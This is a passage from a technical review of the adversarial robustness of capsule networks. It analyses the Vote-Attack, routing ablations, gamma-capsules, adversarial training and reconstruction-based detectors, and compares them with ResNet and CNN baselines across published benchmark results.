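3. Squash the average, and take the logarithm of its length as the class's logit.
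4. Compute the cross-entropy loss from these logits and the correct label.
5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels and change the image as FGSM, PGD or another standard attack would.

As a formula, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{H}\Big(\log\Big\|g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_v^i(x+\delta)\Big)\Big\|,\ y\Big)$$

where $f_v^i$ computes the votes of primary capsule i, N is the number of primary capsules, g is the squashing function and $\mathcal{H}$ applies a softmax and the cross-entropy loss. The attacker leaves out routing only while constructing the perturbation. The network that classifies the finished image still has it.

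The attack is much stronger when it averages the votes before computing the loss. Gu and colleagues also tried squashing each vote before averaging, which worked about as well and left 4.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. When they instead computed a loss for each vote and averaged the losses, robust accuracy was 43.31%. They explain that a few very strong votes then dominate the gradient. A researcher who had tried only this last version could have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

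### What the Vote-Attack found

The test compared ResNet-18 with a capsule network that used the same convolutional layers to produce 1,024 primary capsules. ResNet-18 and the capsule network were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 92.2% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% and 94.2% on SVHN. The L∞ attacks had a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had an L2 budget of 1.0. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

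| Dataset | Network and what the attack targets | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, logits | 16.6% | 0.15% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| | Capsule network, output capsules | 44.55% | 24.43% | 17.30% | 26.55% | 18.91% |
| | Capsule network, votes | 26.21% | 8.12% | 4.83% | 20.83% | 6.66% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18, logits | 14.57% | 2.90% | 0.06% | 3.05% | 2.16% |
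| | Capsule network, output capsules | 58.32% | 50.25% | 34.82% | 45.76% | 44.29% |
| | Capsule network, votes | 49.16% | 31.46% | 8.11% | 39.31% | 27.94% |

Under PGD, targeting the votes (Vote-Attack) removed roughly three quarters of the capsule network's robust accuracy on both datasets. The network and the attack budget were the same, so the higher accuracy without vote targeting was due to a weaker attack. Vote-Attack also lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained capsule networks, though by less, and helped attackers evade reconstruction-based detection.

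FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot get stuck partway through a search. Switching its target to the votes still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.55% to 26.21% (FGSM column), so the ordinary gradient already gave a less effective attack direction at the clean image.

The perturbation sizes suggest that the ordinary gradient also changes direction from step to step. Gu and colleagues summed the absolute changes to all pixel values on CIFAR-10 images for which every attack had succeeded. After BIM's 10 iterations, the total was 53.1 for ResNet-18, 28.8 for the capsule network when the attack targeted its outputs and 43.7 when it targeted its votes. Steps in different directions partly cancel, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the gradients are more consistent when the attacker targets the votes. With PGD, which ran for 50 iterations, the two totals for the capsule network were almost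 equal, but the Vote-Attack still succeeded on many more images, so slow convergence explains only part of the difference.

Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing obfuscates the gradients, but their experiment does not isolate routing, because the Vote-Attack also changes the input to the squashing function. Routing sums 1,024 votes with initial weights of 0.1, so the first sum is about 102 times as long as the average that the Vote-Attack uses. If the sum has length 3, the average has length 0.03, where the squashing curve has not begun to flatten. A 1% change in the average then changes the logit by about 0.02 for both the right and wrong classes. The attack therefore removes both the routing loop and the ninefold imbalance, and either change could explain its success. An attack on the routed output with the arctanh conversion would help separate the two explanations.

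### How the votes change

To see what an attack does inside the network, Gu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each vote and the output capsule of its class. A vote with a positive cosine supports the class, one with a negative cosine opposes it, and one with a cosine near zero has almost no effect.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, most votes for the right class supported it. After an ordinary PGD attack on the output capsules, most of these votes had cosines near zero, so the right class lost much of its support. Votes for the strongest wrong class became longer, and routing gave them larger weights. With the Vote-Attack, more votes opposed the right class, fewer supported it, and support for the wrong class grew further.

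Supporters of capsules had argued that an attacker would find it hard to make capsules agree on a wrong class. The attacks here produced such agreement even though they were untargeted, and routing then amplified it. Forcing the network to predict a specific wrong class was harder. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD succeeded on 65.9% of images when it attacked the output capsules and 75.4% when it attacked the votes, compared with 99.97% on ResNet-18. On SVHN, however, attacking the votes instead raised the fooling rate from 68.9% to 91.7%, so much of the apparent protection there had also come from a weak attack.

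Small shifts and rotations removed most of the remaining robustness on CIFAR-10. A camera in a moving car constantly produces such shifts. When Gu and colleagues shifted the images by up to 2 pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, the capsule network classified 86.1% correctly without an attack. PGD on the output capsules reduced accuracy to 5.8%, and PGD on the votes reduced it to 1.15%.

### The time an attack takes

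Skipping routing also reduces computation. Gu and colleagues measured the average time to make one adversarial example on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia V100 GPU.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | Capsule network, output capsules | Capsule network, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 325 ms | 472 ms | 415 ms |
| DeepFool | 187 ms | 608 ms | 295 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner | 409 ms | 613 ms | 448 ms |

The saving is 12% for PGD, 27% for Carlini-Wagner and 51% for DeepFool. In their survey, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues mention that attacks on capsule networks are slow when they discuss the networks' resistance to attack. But taking half a second instead of a third of a second would hardly deter an attacker, and Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing down each attack does not make a defence more robust.

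### Why the remaining advantage is uncertain

The capsule network still has 4.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18 has none. Gu and colleagues do not count this as proof of an advantage, because the capsule network has more parameters and stronger attacks may be found.

The extra parameters probably explain little. Each of the 1,024 primary capsules has 8 input values and 160 output values, so the transformation matrices contain about 1.3 million parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet-18. Stronger attacks are a more serious concern, because the paper's own appendix may already contain one. PGD examples made on ResNet-18 transferred to the capsule network at a rate of 97.5%. If this is the share of images that the capsule network misclassified, its accuracy on these examples was about 2.5%, lower than under the Vote-Attack.

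An attacker with no access to the capsule network would then have done better than one with full access, which is one of the five warning signs. There may be an ordinary explanation, since Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the ResNet-18 layers that both networks use, and they do not define the rate exactly. Whatever the cause, an attacker could use the same examples, so a fair estimate of robustness has to count the network as failing on an image if any attack within the budget succeeds.

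The Vote-Attack leaves routing out of both the output and the gradient computation, which may not be the most effective approach. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a troublesome layer in both was either completely ineffective or many times less effective than replacing it only in the gradient. An attacker could instead run the routing normally and treat the resulting coupling coefficients as constants when computing the gradient. Gu and colleagues considered backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) but judged it difficult to approximate several rounds of routing, and they report no such test.

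According to the Vote-Attack paper, the attack needs changes before it can be used on some other designs. With EM routing, for instance, an attacker might have to target the capsules' separate presence values as well as the votes. The Vote-Attack results therefore do not directly test the EM-routing network that Hinton and colleagues found robust in 2018.

### Warning signs in earlier results

None of the earlier capsule papers checked its results against the full list of warning signs. The interpretations below are inferences from their published numbers, and each number could have explanations other than obfuscated gradients.

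The 2018 test by Hinton and colleagues shows one possible sign of a weak attack, because untargeted FGSM never pushed their capsule network's accuracy below random guessing. An attacker with a large enough budget should be able to reduce any network's accuracy to zero, so the attack was inadequate at large budgets. The result doesn't show why, though a large single step can overshoot the region where the wrong answer lies.

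In the experiments by Michels and colleagues, DeepFool needed larger perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on three of the four capsule networks but on none of the CNNs. This is suspicious because DeepFool had the easier, untargeted task.

Either misleading gradients or DeepFool's reliance on a linear approximation could produce this pattern. For a capsule whose summed votes have length 3, the output is 0.9 and the slope is 0.06. Linear extrapolation from that point gives 13 as the amount the sum must shrink to bring the output down to 0.1, but the true amount is 2.7. The gradient is correct at that point, but the linear approximation is poor further away. Michels and colleagues also limited the length of each step, which may have affected the two networks differently.

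Sampling is another possible explanation, because the DeepFool distances come from 1,000 random images and the Carlini-Wagner distances from a separate sample of 500. If the standard deviation of the distances is about equal to their mean, the gaps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are just under two standard errors, so chance could have reversed the order on those datasets. The gap on SVHN is more than five standard errors. Even equal distances on the capsule networks would be odd, since DeepFool's perturbations were 24% to 39% shorter than Carlini-Wagner's on the CNNs.

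The results for universal perturbations are closer to a warning sign of a weak attack. On SVHN, the perturbations that Michels and colleagues computed on the CNN worked about as well against the capsule network as those computed from its own gradients, which were more than three times as long. The problem is probably the method, which averages single-step perturbations over a batch of images. If the capsule network's gradients vary more between images than the CNN's, they partly cancel in the average, even if each is useful for its own image.

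Other results from the same paper are evidence against severe gradient obfuscation. On the capsule networks, the boundary attack, which uses no gradients, needed perturbations 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as those of Carlini-Wagner, so gradients evidently helped the attacker a great deal. The arctanh conversion may be one reason they were useful, since it removes the distortion from squashing.

In *RobCaps*, an attack with no limit on the perturbation still failed on some images. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner did not fool DeepCaps on 66 of 500 images, and it failed on 257 when Marchisio and colleagues put self-routing in the last layer. These were all failures of the search, because an attacker with no limit can always succeed by replacing the image with one of the target class. The paper's PGD results support this. With a budget of 0.05, which limits the perturbation's L2 length to 2.0 on a 40 ×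 40 image, PGD reduced DeepCaps to 1.2% accuracy, so almost every digit had an adversarial example for some wrong class close to it.

The simplest explanation for the failures is that the attacks were limited to 10 iterations. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as each attack needed to converge. Ten iterations may be too few even when the gradients are good, so the failures do not show that DeepCaps obfuscates its gradients. The fooling rates in *RobCaps* partly measure how quickly the attack makes progress, and an attacker could run it for longer.

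If repeated routing hides the gradients, DeepCaps should be easier to attack with only one round of routing. Marchisio and colleagues made that change in the same paper, and the results were mixed. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the single-round version lost accuracy faster than the full version as the budget grew, as expected. On MNIST, however, the Carlini-Wagner fooling rate fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. The PGD result deserves more weight because the Carlini-Wagner search was so short, but the two results do not settle whether repeated routing hides the gradients.

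### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard way to reduce the risk of relying on one badly tuned attack. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and a black-box random search. As *CIFS* (2021), a paper on making CNNs more robust, explains, a network counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 20% accuracy, but with no correctly classified images in common, the combined robust accuracy is zero.

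AutoAttack's random search would be a useful check for capsule networks because it does not need gradients through the routing. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions uses a loss that does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, which helps when two types of network produce scores on different scales. That loss would not remove the difference between the logarithm and arctanh conversions, because they change long and short capsules by different factors. AutoAttack would still need to be run with more than one conversion.

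*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at the usual budget of 8/255, AutoAttack changes images so much that a simple detector can catch nearly all the altered ones. It also reports that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution rises. These objections concern how well the benchmark represents practical attacks. They do not invalidate a network's failure on it, since the misclassified images are still adversarial examples within the stated budget.

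A fixed set of attacks also cannot cover every design, so Athalye and colleagues call for an adaptive attack, built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The Vote-Attack is an early example for capsule networks. Other candidates are an attack that holds the coupling coefficients constant and one that starts from adversarial examples made on a CNN with the same early layers. An image should count as robust only if all of these attacks and AutoAttack fail on it. Adding minimum-norm attacks, which Scionis and colleagues combined into an ensemble in 2026, would also give the smallest perturbation known to fool the network on each image.

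Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no capsule network tested with AutoAttack, although such a test may exist elsewhere. The strongest attack Hu and colleagues used in 2025 was ten-step BIM. Gu and colleagues had reported in 2021 that this attack did not converge on their capsule network.

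## Which parts of the network matter, and what adversarial training changes

If routing by agreement protects a capsule network, a version without it should be easier to fool. In *RobCaps*, Marchisio and colleagues tested this with three versions of DeepCaps: one with the usual three rounds of dynamic routing, one with a single round, and one with self-routing in its last layer. They call the single-round version "without dynamic routing" because all routing scores are zero in the first round, so every vote counts equally.

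### Removing or replacing routing

The table gives the average distortion and the fooling rate under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Dataset | Three rounds | Single round | Self-routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24, 86.8% | 1.62, 74.0% | 2.28, 48.6% |
| GTSRB | 1.16, 98.8% | 1.27, 84.11% | 1.02, 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34, 100% | 0.46, 100% | 0.52, 99.2% |

The version with full dynamic routing had the highest fooling rate on MNIST and GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10 it took the least distortion to fool. Out of 500 MNIST images, the attack fooled it on 64 more than the single-round version and 191 more than the self-routing version, differences far too large to be explained by the choice of images. But the attack stopped after at most 10 iterations, so a longer search might shrink these gaps.

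The PGD results are harder to interpret. According to the text of *RobCaps*, the single-round version was slightly less robust on MNIST, and its accuracy fell faster on CIFAR-10 as the budget grew. If this is correct, dynamic routing helped on both datasets, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that it adds little. However, *RobCaps* introduces the CIFAR-10 result with "on the contrary", which suggests that it was the opposite of the MNIST result, so the sentence may name the wrong version. If it does, the PGD and Carlini-Wagner results agree on CIFAR-10, and the PGD result there no longer supports the suspicion that repeated routing hides the gradients.

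Marchisio and colleagues explain that routing might even do harm because the transformation matrices learn some false relations between features and classes, which routing amplifies along with the true ones. This matches the PGD results, in which routing gave larger weights to votes for the wrong class.

Hahn and colleagues had already found that self-routing was the most robust under FGSM, and Gu and Tresp had found the same for their graph pooling under FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. So in three studies, a network that did not route by agreement was the hardest to fool under at least one attack. These results are some evidence against the conjecture that capsule networks look robust because routing obfuscates the gradients. If that were the reason, removing the routing should have made them look less robust. But the replacements might obfuscate gradients too, and none of the three studies attacked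 the votes directly.

Routing may also change little because its weights hardly move. David Peer, Sebastian Stabinger and Antonio Rodríguez-Sánchez of the University of Innsbruck measured this in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*. Their T-score is

$$T = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{avg}}}{\log J}$$

where $H_{\text{avg}}$ is the average entropy of a capsule's coupling coefficients and J is the number of higher-level capsules. T is 0 if every higher-level capsule gets the same weight and 1 if a single one gets all of it. Dynamic routing scored 0.02 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 on smallNORB. With ten higher-level capsules, a score of 0.02 corresponds to a weight of about 0.2 for one of them and 0.09 for each of the others, compared with 0.1 each before routing. If the weights in DeepCaps are similarly even, dropping two of the three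 rounds would change little. The Innsbruck network had an extra hidden layer of 32 capsules, however, and DeepCaps may behave differently.

The more recent *OrthCaps* (2024) routes with sparse attention and removes redundant capsules, on the theory that capsules with short vectors mostly carry noise. Under 40-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, it was 9% more accurate than the original capsule network, and it also beat a seven-layer CNN and a CNN with orthogonal filters. The test does not separate the effects of attention and pruning. The attack also needed 1.72 times as many queries, which the paper counts as a sign of robustness, but this measures the attacker's effort and does not show whether adversarial examples exist.

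### What each component contributes

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* identifies five components, including routing, that set a capsule network apart from a common CNN. Gu and colleagues switched off or replaced these components one at a time. Each cell below gives the result without the component, then with it. The first two columns show accuracy on affine-transformed digits and on overlapping pairs of digits. The third shows the compactness score for rotation, where higher means more compact.

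| Component | Transformed digits | Overlapping digits | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing, instead of equal weights | 93.55% → 90.07% | 90.07% → 93.26% | 0.0325 → 0.0031 |
| Separate transformation matrices, instead of shared ones | 93.55% → 80.49% | 86.44% → 93.26% | not tested |
| Squashing function | 80.42% → 93.55% | 87.24% → 93.26% | 0.0028 → 0.0325 |
| Margin loss, instead of cross-entropy | 94.67% → 93.55% | 91.19% → 93.26% | not tested |
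| Class-conditional reconstruction | 93.49% → 93.55% | 90.17% → 93.26% | 0.0003 → 0.0028 |

For the transformed digits, the starting point was a simplified capsule network with equal weights and shared matrices, because it did better on them than the 2017 design. For the overlapping digits, the starting point was the full network. In the compactness column, the reconstruction row compares two CNNs that both reconstruct the input, but only the second limits the reconstruction to the capsule of one class.

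Routing and separate matrices helped with overlapping digits and hurt with transformed ones. The formula for the votes explains why. If all votes have the same weight c and capsules at different positions share the matrix for class j, the sum becomes

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c\,\mathbf{W}_j\mathbf{u}_i = c\,\mathbf{W}_j\sum_i \mathbf{u}_i$$

With shared matrices, moving a feature changes which capsule responds to it but barely changes the total, so the class capsule's output barely changes either. Global average pooling has the same effect in a CNN. With separate matrices, the moved feature is processed by a different matrix, one that may never have been trained on it. For overlapping digits, however, the network needs the positions to tell the digits apart.

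Squashing was the only component that clearly helped in all three tests. Without it, the network must learn to produce output vectors of particular lengths, which is hard, and it did worse even on its training images.

The size of the ordinary convolutional filters mattered more than any of the five. The original capsule network classified 61.36% of transformed digits correctly with 3 × 3 filters and 86.79% with 11 × 11 filters. Part of an apparent capsule effect can therefore come from an ordinary convolutional layer.

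### Why affine changes do not settle the adversarial question

None of these figures comes from an attack, and affine changes differ from adversarial perturbations in size as well as purpose. Shifting a white stroke by one pixel can change the pixels along its edge by almost the full range from black to white, far more than an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows, let alone 0.031. The two tests therefore use almost entirely different images.

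In the appendix of the Vote-Attack paper, Gu and colleagues combine the two. They took the original capsule network and the CNN that Sabour and colleagues had compared it with, tested both on transformed digits, and then attacked those digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

| Network and what the attack targets | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, logits | 66.08% | 10.18% | 0% |
| Capsule network, output capsules | 79.12% | 15.61% | 4.27% |
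| Capsule network, votes | 79.12% | 10.43% | 1.33% |

Without an attack, the capsule network led by 13 points. When the attack targeted the votes, that lead shrank to 0.25 points under FGSM and 1.33 points under BIM. The network's better handling of geometry gave it almost no protection at this attack budget.

In *RobCaps*, the single-round and full versions of DeepCaps ranked in opposite orders on the two kinds of robustness, as DeepCaps and ResNet20 had on traffic signs. The single-round version classified 79.86% of transformed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.66% for the full version, but according to the text, it did worse under PGD. On transformed traffic signs, the figures were 84.54% and 84.14%, but that difference means little because the paper's summary of key results gives 81.14% for the full version.

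To learn which components matter against attacks, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons in the component study with PGD and the Vote-Attack. *RobCaps* makes a similar comparison, but only for routing. Squashing is the obvious next component to test because it helped so much on clean and transformed images and also distorts the gradients an attacker follows.

### γ-capsules

Peer and colleagues tried to build robustness into the capsules. They call a feature robustly useful if it still correlates with the right label after the worst allowed perturbation. Their γ-capsules should each be active only when the image contains such a feature. Each should also give most of its weight to one higher-level capsule, its parent, so that the active capsules form a tree of parts and wholes.

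Dynamic routing does not produce such a tree. It measures agreement with a scalar product, which grows with the length of the vote, and nothing limits that length. A very long vote can therefore agree strongly with a higher-level capsule that is almost inactive. Scaled-distance-agreement (SDA) routing makes three changes:

1. It shortens any vote that is longer than the output of the capsule casting it.
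2. It measures the distance between the vote and the higher-level capsule's output, so a smaller number means closer agreement.
3. It multiplies the distance by a negative factor before the softmax turns the scores into weights.

The score and the factor are

$$b_{ij} = t_i\,\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}-\mathbf{v}_j\|, \qquad t_i = -\frac{\ln\big(0.9\,(J-1)\big)-\ln 0.1}{0.5\,\max_j\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}-\mathbf{v}_j\|}$$

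The factor is needed because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. If the softmax used the negated raw distances, the largest weight a parent could get would be 1/(1 + 9e⁻²), or about 0.45, with ten parents and about 0.05 with 128. With the factor, a parent half as far away as each of the other nine gets a weight of 0.9. On MNIST the T-score rose to 0.48, compared with 0.31 for EM routing and 0.02 for dynamic routing.

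The robustness results look dramatic. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Dataset | Budget | Dynamic routing | EM routing | SDA routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 55.76% | 10.49% | 97.10% |
| | 0.3 | 0.25% | 0.09% | 92.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.14% | 0% | 71.63% |
| | 0.3 | 0.26% | 0% | 59.01% |
| smallNORB | 0.1 | 20.99% | 7.09% | 64.58% |
| | 0.3 | 0.17% | 0.02% | 34.89% |

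SDA routing was also far more accurate under FGSM. However, Peer and colleagues trained the SDA network on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, and they describe no such training for the other two. Near-zero accuracy at that budget is expected from networks with ordinary training. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a new routing method with that of adversarial training, which is known to make CNNs much more robust. Peer and colleagues did not attack the two additional networks needed to separate these effects, one with dynamic routing and adversarial training and one with SDA routing and ordinary training.

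Peer and colleagues also claim an advantage over adversarially trained CNNs. At a budget of 0.5, their network classified 20.11% of MNIST digits correctly, whereas the published accuracy of such a CNN drops to zero beyond 0.3. But no classifier can have 20% robust accuracy at that budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits. The attack evidently missed many adversarial examples. One likely reason is that 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, so the attack could not use its whole budget unless it started from a random point.

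In 2018, FGSM never pushed Hinton and colleagues' EM-routing network below chance (20%) on smallNORB. In the Innsbruck paper's baseline tests, FGSM reduced an EM-routing network to 15.27% accuracy on the same dataset at a budget of 0.3, and PGD reduced it to 7.09% at 0.1. This was not a close replication, because the Innsbruck network used another researcher's implementation and classified only 83.10% of clean images correctly, against 98.2% in 2018. Still, EM routing alone evidently does not keep a network above chance under attack.

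### Adversarial training on equal terms

Adversarial training changes the goal of training. Instead of lowering the loss on clean images, the procedure looks for parameters θ that keep it low on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum for every batch of images, and the network then learns from the perturbed images. This takes a lot of computation, especially for a capsule network. Robust training usually also lowers accuracy on clean images.

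In the Vote-Attack paper, Gu and colleagues adversarially trained the same ResNet-18 and capsule network as in their main experiment, with the same perturbation budgets. They made the training examples with 8 steps of PGD on the ResNet's logits or the capsule network's output capsules, and tested with 40 steps. They also trained a second capsule network with a loss that combined the attacks on the output capsules and the votes. Training on the vote attack alone did not work well, because that attack bypasses the routing, and the network can learn to adapt its routing to those perturbations without becoming robust in general.

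The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Network and training | Clean accuracy | Attack on logits or output capsules | Attack on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| | Capsule network, adversarial | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| | Capsule network, adversarial with votes | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18, adversarial | 87.9% | 36.05% | – |
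| | Capsule network, adversarial | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| | Capsule network, adversarial with votes | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

Under the strongest attack reported for each network, the capsule networks no longer have an advantage over ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy is within 0.3 points of ResNet-18's, less than the variation between runs. On SVHN, the capsule network with the usual adversarial training is 5.6 points behind. Including the votes in training reduces the gap to 1.1 points, about the same as the variation between runs, but clean accuracy is then 4 points lower than ResNet-18's. The capsule networks are less accurate on clean images in all four comparisons.

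Adversarial training raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 43.91%, about nine times the 4.83 points that capsules gained with ordinary training. Anyone who needs robustness would use adversarial training whichever network they chose, so the relevant comparison is between adversarially trained networks, where capsules bring no measurable benefit.

Attacking only the output capsules would lead to the opposite conclusion, because under this attack the capsule network trained with votes is 5.7 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points more accurate on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, adding the votes to training raised accuracy by 4.1 points under this attack but by only 0.5 points under the stronger attack on the votes.

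Under attack on CIFAR-10, the capsule network trained with votes and ResNet-18 correctly classify practically the same number of images. The capsule network keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (58%, against 55% for ResNet-18), mainly because its clean accuracy is lower. The experiment covers one capsule design and one CNN, and a better way to train capsule networks may exist.

The 2022 survey by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues gives a much more favourable account. It describes a capsule network, trained to resist the Vote-Attack, whose accuracy falls from 94.7% to 55.3% under PGD. In the Vote-Attack paper, those numbers come from a different experiment on Fashion-MNIST. There, 94.7% is the attack's success rate and 55.3% is the share of attacked images that fooled the classifier and passed a detector.

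### The adversarially trained DeepCaps

Marchisio and colleagues criticized Michels and colleagues for not testing capsule networks with a defence such as adversarial training. In *RobCaps*, they trained DeepCaps on PGD examples with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.005. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under PGD than the ordinary DeepCaps on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not used in training.

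| Dataset | Training | Average distortion | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 1.16 | 98.8% |
| | Adversarial | 1.44 | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.34 | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.84 | 96.6% |

After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 2.5 times as much distortion and failed on 17 of 500 images. The benefit was smaller on traffic signs, where the required distortion rose by about a quarter and the fooling rate fell by the equivalent of one image.

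Adversarial training works on a deep capsule network, and the benefit extends to a different attack. *RobCaps* does not report the same training for ResNet20 or the plain CNN. The experiments first appeared in De Marco's thesis, whose table of contents lists adversarial training only for DeepCaps. If it helped ResNet20 as much as it helped ResNet-18 in the Vote-Attack paper, most of DeepCaps' lead over ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 could disappear.

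## Detecting attacks by reconstructing the input

On CIFAR-10, even the adversarially trained capsule networks in the Vote-Attack paper misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Such a network could still be useful if a second mechanism flagged those images for a person or a backup system to handle. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) acknowledged that capsule networks resisted black-box attacks no better than CNNs, and proposed using the reconstruction network from the 2017 design to detect attacks. In 2019, Qin and colleagues, including all three of them, tested the idea on more attacks and designed one to evade the detector.

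### How the detector works

The network first classifies an image x as f(x). It then reconstructs the image from the vector $\mathbf{v}_{f(x)}$ of the winning capsule alone, and the detector computes the reconstruction error

$$d(x) = \|r(\mathbf{v}_{f(x)}) - x\|_2$$

where r is the reconstruction network, and flags the image as adversarial if d(x) is above a threshold θ.

The reconstruction network has learned to reconstruct images of each class from that class's capsule. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 3, the reconstruction comes from the capsule for 3, so it should look like a 3 or a blur, either of which would differ from the input. Frosst and colleagues used FGSM to alter a 6 and a 9 so that the network classified them as 1. The reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the altered digits did.

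The researchers set the threshold θ at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images. With 10,000 such images, θ is the error that 500 of them exceed, so the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean inputs. Choosing θ this way requires no examples of attacks. Both papers note that the threshold should depend on how likely an attack is, but neither tunes it.

Qin and colleagues score the detector by its undetected rate. For an untargeted attack on N images this is

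$$R_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq y_i\ \text{and}\ d(x_i')\le\theta\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the attacked image fools the classifier and the detector does not flag it, and 0 otherwise. Earlier researchers reported the share of all attacked images that a detector flags, but an attack that fails to change the classification does not need to be flagged. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 of 100 images and the detector flags 60 of those 90, the undetected rate is 30%.

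### Two CNNs with the same detector

This method does not require capsules, so the researchers also built two CNNs with reconstruction networks. CNN+CR (conditional reconstruction) divides the activations of its last hidden layer into one group per class. The sum of each group is the logit for its class, and only the group with the largest sum goes to the reconstruction network. CNN+R reconstructs the image from the entire layer.

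All three networks had the same number of parameters and the same reconstruction network, so they were more closely matched than the networks in most capsule comparisons. Their error rates on clean images were almost equal on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, the capsule network misclassified 10.7% of clean images, compared with 9.3% for CNN+CR and 9.5% for CNN+R.

### Attackers who ignore the detector

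Qin and colleagues first ran standard white-box attacks, which try only to fool the classifier. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets, and PGD ran for 200 to 1,000 steps. Each cell gives the success rate of the untargeted attack, then the undetected rate.

| Dataset | Attack | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 99%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
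| | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 19% | 100%, 28% | 100%, 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 87%, 51% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 34% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 68% | 100%, 72% | 100%, 87% |
| SVHN | PGD | 99%, 68% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 94% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 95% |

PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of the MNIST digits, but the detector caught every one. The detector also caught every PGD attack on both CNNs, so this result is stronger evidence for the detector than for capsules. Under Carlini-Wagner, however, the capsule network had the lowest undetected rate on MNIST.

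The paper's abstract states that capsule networks always did better than CNNs, but its own results include exceptions. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD got past the capsule network's detector about twice as often as it got past CNN+CR's, and on SVHN, CNN+CR did slightly better under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gu and colleagues later repeated the Fashion-MNIST test with PGD. They measured an undetected rate of 51.4% for the capsule network, practically the same as in the original test, but 67.9% for CNN+CR and 75.7% for CNN+R. The capsule network therefore went from worst of the three to best because the CNNs' results changed so much.

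The perfect score on MNIST may be largely due to the size of the perturbation. A budget of 0.3 lets PGD add noise with an L2 length of up to 8.4 to a digit. A network trained to draw clean digits is unlikely to reproduce that noise, so the reconstruction error would be large even if the network drew the right digit. Carlini-Wagner needs far less noise and is harder to detect. Frosst and colleagues also found that their detector flagged altered images whether or not the classification had changed. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues measured an undetected rate of 33.1% under ordinary PGD, even though their attack fooled the classifier less often, on 77.9% of images. A smaller budget or fewer steps could explain both differences.

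In the black-box test, the attacker trained a separate network of the same design as the target and transferred adversarial examples from it. On MNIST, untargeted PGD examples fooled the capsule network on 8.5% of images, CNN+CR on 32.6% and CNN+R on 27.6%, and the detectors caught all of them. However, the test attacked the capsule network only with examples made on another capsule network. Examples made on a CNN might have been more effective, since Michels and colleagues found that universal perturbations made on a CNN transferred well to capsule networks.

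### Corrupted digits

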